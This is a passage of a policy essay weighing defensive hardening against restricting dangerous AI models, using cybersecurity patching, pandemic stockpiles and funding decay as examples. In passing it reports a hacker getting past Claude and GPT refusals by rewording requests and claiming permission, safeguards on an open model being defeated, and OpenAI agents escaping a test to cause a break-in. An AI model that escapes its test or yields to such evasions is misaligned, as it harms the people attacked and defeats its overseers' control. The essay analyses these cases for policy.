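Defenders' models were clearly ahead of attackers' in November 2026. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own risk scale. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Before the release, AI had helped find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

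Most defenders cannot use that lead, though. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only customers in the top tier (Daybreak Red) could use, completed 95% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% for customers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. An attacker can avoid refusals by running an open model that has been trained not to refuse. For this kind of work, a defender without top-tier access may therefore be worse off than an attacker with an older model. Routine tasks such as code review are less affected, and Daybreak Blue removes many of the blocks on them.

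The defenders who do have access still need time to fix the flaws they find. Suppose they find a flaw as soon as their model is ready, and an open model able to find the same flaw arrives five months later. If the fix takes 95 days to write, release and install, users are protected with nearly two months to spare. But organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025. For computers that nobody updates, the five-month lead only delays the danger.

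Releasing a fix can also end the defender's lead early, because an open model too weak to find a flaw on its own may still work it out from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The attacker then no longer needs a model as good as the defender's best, and a better model for finding flaws doesn't make users install the update any sooner.

### Accelerating defensive technology

One proposed response is to change which technologies arrive first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of this idea called "d/acc" in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and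 "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin's examples include clean indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. Such defences are attractive because they protect everyone without an authority having to decide whom to trust with a dangerous tool.

A common objection is that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's Linux pipeline wrote 948 patches, but it also built 948 working exploits along the way, and a criminal with the same pipeline would leave out the patches. This is a good reason not to call AI bug-finding defensive in itself, but the objection applies much less to air filters and respirators, which are almost useless for attacking anyone.

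Most of those one-sided defences, however, already exist. Schools lack clean air because nobody has installed the equipment, and Moderna paused its Kenyan plant because it had no orders. Inventing a better filter would help a little, but a government that wants to accelerate defence would probably get more from buying and installing what is already on the market.

Buterin is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, but he doesn't rely on it alone. He has also worried that defence may not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two as a last resort.

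### Giving defenders the better models first

AI companies have mostly chosen instead to give defenders earlier or less restricted access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, described the company's first such scheme as a pilot for "defensive acceleration". The phrase is Buterin's, but OpenAI's method differs from his because OpenAI decides who counts as a defender.

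OpenAI's partner programme partly addresses the usual complaint about vetting, which is that it leaves out small organisations. Since June, security companies such as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike have been able to build OpenAI's models into their products, so a hospital can benefit from the models without applying for access or employing anyone who could use them. This doesn't help an organisation that can't afford those products.

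Wider access also increases the risk of a leak. If each approved account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen or misused in a year, the chance of at least one such case among 1,000 accounts would be 63%. OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, and since September it has required individual Daybreak users to log in with physical security keys. A stolen account is still much less dangerous than published weights, because the company can monitor the account and close it.

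Early access to a model works best when the people who get it can also release the fix, as Mozilla can with Firefox. When they can't, companies should provide reviewers and money along with the model. For pandemics, access to a better model matters less than arrangements such as trial funding and agreements for moving samples, which were not in place when the Bundibugyo outbreak began.

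## Do defences last once they are built?

Governments tend to spend heavily on trials, trained staff and stored masks after a disaster, then cut back before the next one. Masks expire and staff move on, so these defences may not be there when the next emergency begins. A few countries have avoided this cycle, mostly by giving a defence dedicated funding and making someone legally responsible for it.

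### How fast a defence wears out

Suppose a defence loses a share *d* of its strength each year as equipment ages and trained people leave. If its level this year is *L* and the government adds new spending of *I*, next year's level is

(1 − *d*) × *L* + *I*

If *d* is 20% and there is no new spending, 80% of the defence is left after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three. To keep the defence at level *L*, the government has to spend *dL* a year replacing what is lost. Constant annual spending of *I* can therefore sustain a level of only *I*/*d*, however much the government spent at the start. At 20%, $1 billion a year sustains a defence worth $5 billion.

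Each plan in the table spends about $10 billion over ten years on a defence that loses 20% of its value a year. The figures are the value of the defence in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion in the first year | 10 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Spend $1 billion every year | 1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Spend $3.6 billion first, then $0.7 billion a year | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

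Spending everything at once, as usually happens with emergency money, gives the most protection for the first five years and the least from the sixth year on. This suits a danger that will soon pass, but a government that doesn't know when the next attack will come is better off building a smaller defence and maintaining it.

The right value of *d* depends on the defence. Nearly half of the people who worked in American state and local health departments in 2017 had left by 2021, which is about 14% a year, though the pandemic drove some of them out. A flood wall lasts much longer. Disposable respirators typically have a shelf life of five years, so a stockpile bought in equal yearly batches loses 20% a year. If the government buys them all at once, the stockpile loses nothing for five years and then expires all at once.

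Testing can slow this loss cheaply. Since 1986, the US government has tested some of its stored medicines as they near their expiry dates and kept those that still work. A 2006 analysis found that the expiry dates of 88% of the tested batches could be extended, by an average of five and a half years. But the programme covers only federal stocks, so states have had to throw away medicines that the federal government might have kept.

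### From the anthrax letters to COVID-19

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress began giving states yearly grants to prepare for health emergencies, starting with about $940 million in 2002. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) puts the grants at $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, which is less than half the 2002 amount after inflation. The decline began early, with Alabama's grant falling from $15.6 million in 2003 to $13 million in 2007, according to *Public Health Preparedness: Mobilizing State by State*.

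Nobody can say how much protection the states lost as a result. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the US health department doesn't collect information on whether states have the 19 abilities it wants them to have, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. States have to hold exercises and write plans to get the money, but they don't have to demonstrate the abilities. The government knows *I* in the formula but not *L*.

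One-off money also helps explain why the national stockpile had so few N95 respirators in 2020. Congress provided special funds in 2006 to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Fortune (2020) reports that officials used up much of the resulting stock in the 2009 pandemic. They sent out 85 million N95s that year. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that manufacturers asked the government to restock immediately, and that an association of state health officials repeated the request in 2010. But the money for replacements would have had to come from the stockpile's ordinary budget of about $600 million a year, and its managers gave priority to drugs and equipment for other emergencies. By 2020, 5 million of the remaining N95s had expired.

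The masks would have been cheap to replace. At $1 each, 85 million would have cost about 14% of one year's budget, and buying a fifth as many every year after that would have cost about 3%. But the managers had other gaps to fill. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023) found that the stockpile's funding had not kept pace with its growing role. Officials had also finished required planning reviews late, so the stockpile relied on dated information.

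California made a similar saving with worse results. In 2006, the state set up an emergency reserve. *Governors were warned of a pandemic years ago, told to stockpile* (Levine, 2020) lists its contents as 50 million masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and three 200-bed mobile hospitals. The reserve cost more than $200 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Q&A* (2020). The state stopped paying the $5.8 million annual upkeep in 2011, when it faced a $26 billion deficit.

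That closed about 0.02% of the deficit. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, a 2011 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that neglected field hospitals would be practically useless, because staff would have to test and recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines before the hospitals could open. The state gave the ventilators away, and in 2020 reporters were trying to trace them while Californian hospitals rationed masks.

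Other states let their preparations lapse too. South Carolina's health department reported in December 2008 that federal money for pandemic influenza had ended and the state had not replaced it. Former officials told Levine that new leaders didn't know what their predecessors had learned and some states held fewer drills. Many governors assumed that Washington would supply whatever they lacked, although the national stockpile was meant for regional emergencies. Each level of government could therefore save money by relying on another.

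### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether politicians gain anything by preparing for disasters. They combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires in more than 3,000 counties. They compared how well the president's party did in each county with what the government had spent there in the previous three years, allowing for lasting differences between counties, national conditions at each election and the party's previous result.

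When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on disaster preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, assuming that the investment loses 6% of its value a year. By the same formula, a loss of 20% a year would cut the $15 to about $5, so a government that lets its defences decay loses most of the benefit.

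These figures are averages for natural disasters, so the return on preparing for a pandemic could be quite different. Governments probably choose the most useful projects first, so an additional dollar would prevent less damage than the average dollar already spent. The voting result could mean that voters don't value prevention, or that they value it but don't know who paid for it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters value disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Most people who distrusted the government also favoured prevention. People may give a more public-spirited answer in a survey than in a polling booth, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other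 measures.

Politicians seem to misjudge public support for disaster preparedness. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. But Gilens and colleagues note that the state legislators in that study thought their voters cared more about relief. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

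Publicity might therefore help. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave grants to selected towns and cities and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points better in counties containing these communities than in other counties. Something else about the counties could explain the difference. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with reducing the damage from that earthquake.

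Interest also fades among people who have lived through a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. Part of the drop comes from asking for one priority instead of two, and some repairs had been finished by then, but it is still very large for a city that depends on its levees.

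### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Much of the money that strengthened American public health after 2020 came from emergency laws with end dates. In March 2025, the Trump administration moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, arguing that the pandemic was over. Courts blocked part of the cancellation.

The Trump administration cut vaccine development in 2025. In May, it cancelled awards worth about $766 million to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic influenza. On 5 August, it announced that it would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials said that mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, but many vaccine scientists disputed this. Moderna had used mRNA technology to design its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so the cuts reduced support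 for one of the quickest ways to respond to a new virus.

The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting the state preparedness grants by 52%, according to ASPPH's *Friday Letter*, but Congress kept them at $735 million. The budget also proposed cutting CDC's wastewater network from about $125 million a year to $25 million. The network was still operating in autumn 2026, when CDC awarded its new testing contract.

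Approval by Congress doesn't guarantee that a health department will get the money, though. In February 2026, Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for more public health funding, reported in *United States Measles Elimination Status* that hundreds of millions of dollars in CDC grants to states and communities had just been cancelled. It is hard to hire a permanent laboratory technician with a grant that may be cancelled halfway through the year.

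CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost staff over the same period. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, had left by June 2025 (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reports that the White House resented what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views, so fading attention doesn't explain these losses.

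The agency may replace some of the staff it lost. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency's acting director planned to hire 300 people, and that members of Congress had asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts. The 300 recruits would fill fewer than a third of the empty posts. Lost knowledge is harder to replace. Those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's system for warning organisations about ransomware.

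An expiring contract nearly interrupted another basic service, the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that developers, security companies and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue with funding from CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it by 11 months at the last minute. The catalogue has kept going, but some members of its board set up a foundation to look for other funding, and the European Union opened its own database of flaws a month later.

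A defence can also decay because people stop using it. On 17 November 2026, the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held for 26 years. Trust for America's Health's *Statement on the United States Losing Its Measles Elimination Status* (2026) attributes the loss to falling vaccination rates. A population's immunity declines as children are born without it, so doctors have to keep vaccinating even when nobody has seen a case for years. The share of American children vaccinated against measles when they started school fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and in some communities it is far lower.

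### Defences that have kept their funding

In 1953, a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The country spent the next four decades building dams and storm barriers, and has kept funding flood defence since. A law that took effect in 2012 created the Delta Fund, which provides more than €1 billion a year, and the government plans the fund's spending more than a decade ahead. An independent commissioner proposes a programme to the government every year. Elected regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, maintain the dykes and collect their own taxes to pay for the work.

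Dutch law also sets a safety standard for each stretch of the main flood defences, and the water boards have to check regularly whether they meet it. GAO found that American health preparedness lacked this kind of regular measurement of the defence itself. The Dutch defences could still be neglected, since well over a thousand kilometres of dyke need strengthening by 2050 and parliament could cut the fund. But a minister who wanted to cut it would have to do so openly, against a published plan and a legal standard.

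Finland pays for its emergency stocks through a charge on fuel and electricity. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, so the stocks don't compete with schools and hospitals for funding every year. The law also requires companies that make or import certain essential medicines to hold several months' supply. They sell the oldest packets first and replace them, so the reserve stays fresh at little extra cost. Finland's civil defence shelters also serve as car parks, sports halls and swimming pools, and their owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours.

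A permanent fund had maintained Finland's stockpile, so when COVID-19 arrived the country could send stored masks to its hospitals while many other countries had almost none. Finland still needed more, but its stockpile agency was not good at buying in an emergency. It hurriedly bought millions of euros' worth of Chinese masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned in April 2020.

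South Korea changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The changes let regulators authorise new tests quickly in an emergency, gave investigators more power to trace contacts, and required large hospitals to install isolation rooms that keep contaminated air from escaping. On 27 January 2020, health officials asked companies to develop COVID-19 tests, and they authorised the first one eight days later.

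South Korea is weaker evidence of durability than the Netherlands or Finland, because less than five years passed between its MERS outbreak and COVID-19. The defences that depended on continued spending also did worse than the new legal powers, which cost almost nothing to keep. After MERS, the government planned specialised hospitals for infectious diseases, but none had opened when COVID-19 arrived.

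These three countries relied on some combination of protected funding, legal duties and everyday use. Protected funding keeps *I* from falling when attention moves elsewhere. A legal duty assigns the work to somebody who can't quietly drop it, such as a drug importer or a water board. Everyday use lowers *d*, because people notice a broken pump or an expired medicine when they rely on it. It also gives them a reason to pay besides preparing for a rare disaster.

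The same features have helped defences last in the United States. More than twenty years after the September 2001 attacks, airliners still have reinforced cockpit doors, because the law requires them and airlines recover the cost through fares. Protected funding has been less secure. Air passengers pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip, but since 2014 Congress has diverted part of the money to reduce the federal deficit.

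Three well-known successes can't show how often such arrangements fail elsewhere. All three countries also had unusually strong reasons to keep preparing. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, Finland has a long border with Russia, and South Korea had a recent epidemic. Voters have no similar reminder of a threat that nobody has yet experienced, such as an engineered pandemic. Everyday use may matter most for defences against threats of this kind. Schools would benefit from air filters during every flu season, and a hospital that uses reusable respirators for routine work keeps the equipment and the staff's skills ready.

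### Outlasting the capability

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If officials relax restrictions because a defence is ready, they need that defence for as long as anyone can run the model, which could be decades, and a government can stop paying for it in any budget during that time.

Suppose protection is adequate while at least 80% of the defence remains. An unfunded defence that loses 20% a year reaches that limit in one year, and one that loses 6% a year reaches it in three to four years. After that, people are exposed again until the government notices the problem, decides to rebuild and finishes the work. There is no adaptation buffer the second time, because attackers already have the model.

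The cost of relying on a defence therefore includes maintaining it indefinitely. Maintaining the stockpile of reusable respirators in the earlier example would cost about a tenth of the purchase price every year, and a government that budgeted only for the purchase would have a failing stockpile within a decade. Software fixes last better, because once a computer has an update, that flaw stays fixed without further spending. But new code brings new flaws, so somebody still has to pay people to look for them.

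## When can hardening stand in for restriction?

A defence can replace restriction only if it works before attackers can download the model, and few of the defences described so far can be ready that soon. Hardening time in the table covers only build-out, on the generous assumption that governments get no advance warning but decide to act on the day a frontier model first shows the capability. The last column subtracts a diffusion lag of four to seven months, the range AISI measured for hacking. Barry's later estimate falls within that range.

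| Defence | Hardening time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox fix, downloaded automatically | About 1 month | None |
| Software fix in a typical organisation | About 3 months | None, for the quarter of flaws that organisations fully fix |
| DNA screening policy of November 2026 | 11 months | 4 to 7 months |
| New vaccine plant (Melbourne) | About 24 months, plus licensing | 17 to 20 months |
| US wastewater network, to 47% of the population | 27 months | 20 to 23 months |
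| Refitted buildings, with a dedicated programme | 36 months | 29 to 32 months |
| Open-source fixes for Mythos Preview's findings | About 52 months at the 2026 pace | 45 to 48 months |
| Post-quantum keys in US agencies' most important systems | 54 months | 47 to 50 months |
| Half of all buildings, at 4% a year | 17 years | Over 16 years |

The table's rows on pandemic defences use the hacking lag because there is little evidence on biology. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That finding is consistent with the hacking lag but too rough to use in the table. The table leaves out respirators because stored ones work immediately, and vaccines because nobody can start developing one until the virus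 appears.

Real governments also take time to decide. The rule on cockpit doors, the fastest of the four decisions described earlier, took four months, so the shorter lag would be over before any work had started.

### What a month of exposure costs

The harm done during the exposure period depends on how often people attack, how many targets are unprotected and how much damage each success does. A rough estimate multiplies these together:

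Expected loss = months of exposure × attacks per month × share of targets unprotected × damage per success

"Attacks" means the extra attempts that the open model makes possible and that are competent enough to succeed against an unprotected target. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Extortion of small businesses | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Months of exposure | 24 | 1 |
| Extra attacks per month | 500 | 0.0001 (one chance in 10,000) |
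| Share of targets unprotected | 40% | 90% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $10 trillion |
| **Expected loss** | **$96 million** | **$900 million** |

One month of exposure to the pandemic risk costs more than nine times as much as two years of exposure to the extortion. A country willing to accept an expected loss of $100 million could tolerate exposure to the extortion for 25 months, but to the pandemic risk for only about three days.

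The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to calculations of this kind. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can work out the odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophes can do neither, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

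Nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is a good figure, but the pandemic risk would still be the greater concern if that figure were 200 times too high. The extortion costs $4 million a month, and the pandemic risk would have the same expected cost if its monthly chance were about one in 2.25 million.

The same calculation can help decide when to end a restriction. Another month of restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than legitimate users suffer from going without the model. For the extortion, another month prevents at most $4 million of harm, and a month of access to a widely useful open model is probably worth more than that to its users. For the pandemic, another month prevents at most $900 million of harm. The restriction can also be much narrower in that case, because few people need a model with expert virology skills, and an open model without those skills is nearly as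 useful to everyone else.

### What a substitute has to do

Hardening can stand in for restriction only if it is ready within the adaptation buffer. Planners should assume a lag of four months, the short end of the range, because a developer that focuses its training on one skill can catch up quickly.

Hardening also has to cover the weakest of the targets that matter, and high average coverage can hide gaps. If 95% of hospitals have installed a fix and criminals attack at random, 5% of the attacks succeed. If the criminals first scan the internet for hospitals without the fix, nearly all of their attacks succeed. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that full coverage may get harder to afford, because the most powerful AI needs more and more computation to run. Defenders would have to pay for that computation across all their systems, while an attacker could target just one part.

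Attackers will vary their methods, so a defence against a single method won't last. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, and GLM-5.3 got into Firefox through newer flaws. Similarly, a vaccine may fail against a virus altered to evade it. Broader defences do better. Memory-safe code rules out a whole class of flaw, and a respirator filters any airborne particle.

Every defence fails sometimes, so whether hardening can replace restriction depends heavily on whether people can recover from the failures. A company with good backups, for example, can restore its files after an attack. If failures are recoverable, a defence can arrive a few months late or miss a tenth of its targets and still be good enough. But a defence has to meet the other requirements almost perfectly if one failure could kill millions of people.

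And somebody has to keep paying for it, because the open model will still be there after the budget has moved on.

### A browser, a water utility and a pandemic

| | Automatically updated browser | Small water utility | Engineered respiratory disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready within the buffer | Yes | One utility could be, but not all | No |
| Covers the weakest important targets | Nearly | No | No |
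| Works against variants | Partly | Mostly | Respirators and clean air do, vaccines may not |
| Failures are recoverable | Mostly | Usually | No |
| Somebody will maintain it | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| **Can hardening replace restriction?** | **Yes, with faster updates** | **Not yet** | **No** |

Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its main weakness is the patch gap, the time between when attackers can see a fix and when users have it. Suppose the gap is seven days and attackers need two days to turn a fix into an exploit. Users are then exposed for five days, every week if Mozilla ships such a fix weekly. Cutting the gap to two days would end that exposure, but an attacker who matched GLM-5.3's fastest run and built the exploit in 12 hours would still have a day and a half to use it.

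Even so, hardening can replace restriction in Firefox's case. The attack works only on people who visit the attacker's page, and Mozilla pays engineers who can fix a flaw within days. Some victims can't recover, such as a journalist whose files reveal a source, but most can. Users would gain more from fixes a few days sooner than from several more months of restricted models.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over an internet-connected device that regulated water pressure for the utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US officials blamed poor password security. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. An attack like this doesn't require a frontier model, so restricting the newest models would not prevent it.

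The remedies are simple and work against many kinds of attack. A utility can take its control equipment off the internet, change the default passwords and practise running the pumps by hand. This might take a few days, but many small utilities have nobody who knows how. If one visiting engineer spent two and a half days at each utility, 500 engineers could cover 1,000 utilities a week and all 50,000 in about a year. At $200,000 per engineer, that would cost $100 million.

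Hardening can't replace restriction for water utilities yet. It probably could about a year after somebody paid for the work, but a year is longer than the diffusion lag. The federal government has also struggled to require even an inspection. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their routine surveys of water systems. Three states sued, water industry groups joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. Until the utilities are hardened, delaying a more capable open model helps only if engineers are visiting them to do that work during the delay.

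In a pandemic, a new respiratory virus can spread from any unprotected city to all the others, so partial coverage protects people much less than it does with software. The better building defences take years to put in place, and nobody can undo the deaths.

The quickest useful measures may be those that stop people from making the virus. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. They want governments to screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get round these checks. This would make attacks less frequent but no less deadly.

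Governments therefore need restriction for as long as it works, but it probably won't work for long enough. No restriction has plausibly gained more than about six months so far. The table gives 29 to 32 months of exposure for refitted buildings, and a six-month delay would cut that by about a fifth. Even together, the two approaches are not quick enough unless governments start on the slow defences well before a dangerous model exists. Reusable respirators for essential workers are a good first purchase.

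### The case for relying on hardening

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on hardening much more widely. They argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a model often has no information about how its output will be used. Someone asking for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and each step of a phishing campaign can look innocent on its own. Email filters and browser warnings work regardless of who wrote the message.

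They also argue that restriction is brittle. If someone steals a model, or a discovery makes training much cheaper, the protection disappears at once, and the damage is greater if society has neglected its other defences. Hardening spreads protection over many places, so no single failure removes all of it.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to "extraordinary" government measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens companies instead of the people who do the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They don't reject everything that slows a release. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, and think testing before release could help by giving defenders more time.

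Supporters of hardening point to the history of computing. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Online shopping and banking now depend on encryption.

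These precedents come from software, though, where society could recover from its early mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Programmers learned from those attacks and built better defences. It would be unacceptable to learn how to defend against engineered pandemics by suffering them first. The older tools also mostly found flaws, and a person had to build the attack, whereas Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do both.

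Their explanation of why governments neglect hardening raises a problem for their conclusion. A president can restrict a model with one order, but hardening requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US government is bad at this. If they are right, a country that chose hardening over restriction might end up with neither. They reply that the government has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

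*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, reaches a similar policy with a shorter argument. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Its main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server he was using for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules, and each time he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model, and wants governments to prepare for everyone having a Mythos 5-level model on their desk.

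The example is good evidence that refusals in a public model don't restrict much, but weaker evidence against vetted access, which would have required the hacker to get approval first. When Uren wrote in June, no open model matched Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out two months later, so the forecast was sound, but Mozilla and others had used the time before its release. The debate is moot only for abilities that have already spread. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but some abilities still seem not to have spread and could be restricted.

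### The case for keeping restrictions

The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Papadatos's main argument is that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

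The patching data support Papadatos. A typical organisation takes 43 days to install an important fix, and in that time a gang that changed tactics weekly could change them six times.

OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test caused the break-in that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, takes the opposite view and says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues from the same incident that guardrails on closed models can hamper defenders.

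Delangue and Papadatos describe different kinds of defender. One team can write a browser fix and send it to everybody, so one success can stop millions of attacks. A hospital with its own ageing servers has to install each fix itself. If it moved those systems to a supplier that installs fixes centrally, it would adapt at the supplier's speed. Hospitals won't become quick on their own, so without such a move, Papadatos's argument would justify restriction for as long as they stay slow, which could be decades.

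Companies that sell closed models also warn about open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Anthropic's protected models. OpenAI and Anthropic would both profit from limits on open competitors, but SaferAI, a non-profit, found a similar difference in safeguards.

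Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open models running on their own servers, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Attackers would then need neither the hardware nor the skill to run a large model. This strengthens the case against publishing the next dangerous model, but restricting that model would do nothing about the ones criminals already have.

### Restriction as a bridge

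A middle position is to restrict a capability only until a particular defence is ready. Toner supports limited delay for this purpose, and Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to controls on capabilities. This position may have more support than it appears to have in public debate. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation sound as if they want a permanent ban but, when pressed, want something like a delay of one or two years before open release.

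A delay works as a stopgap only if people know which defence they are waiting for. Whoever imposes the delay should name that defence, set a target for its coverage, fix a review date and agree beforehand what happens if the defence is late. The examples below show how this might look for two kinds of model, again with illustrative numbers.

| | Model that builds working exploits | Model with expert virology skills |
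|---|---|---|
| Named defence | Fixes for the critical flaws it finds in the most widely used software | DNA screening, and respirators for essential workers |
| Coverage target | Fixes released for 90% of those flaws and installed on 80% of internet-facing servers | Every DNA supplier and buyer, and a fitted respirator for every essential worker |
| Review date | After three months | Every six months |
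| If the defence is late | One extension of two months, then release | Restriction continues, and the government publishes its reasons and funds the missing work |

The first review comes after three months because a rival's open model may be released after four. The two rules for missed deadlines differ because the potential harms differ. If the software fixes are late, more companies will be hacked, but most of them will recover. Releasing the virology model too early could cause irreversible harm, so a missed deadline shouldn't trigger its release.

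Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 had some of these features. It had an end date and vetted testers, but the company tied the date to its own safety testing, not to any outside defence. A hospital or a software project might have been no safer when the delay ended than when it began.

An independent body should judge whether the defence has met its target, because AI developers have a stake in the result. Companies that sell closed models benefit if the target is missed, while those that publish open models benefit if it is met. AISI and CAISI already test models from both kinds of developer, but they would also need people who can measure defences.

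The agreement would bind only the developers who accept it. If another company published a comparable model in the second month, keeping the first one closed would protect almost no one. The restriction on that capability should then end, and all remaining effort should go into defence.

### Delays that never end, and delays that nobody uses

Software always has more flaws to find, so officials who promise to lift a restriction when software is safe may never lift it. A restriction that they reviewed every six months and extended nine times out of ten would last five years on average. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of strong controls where they would stop, and whether they would also require approval for every new model or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

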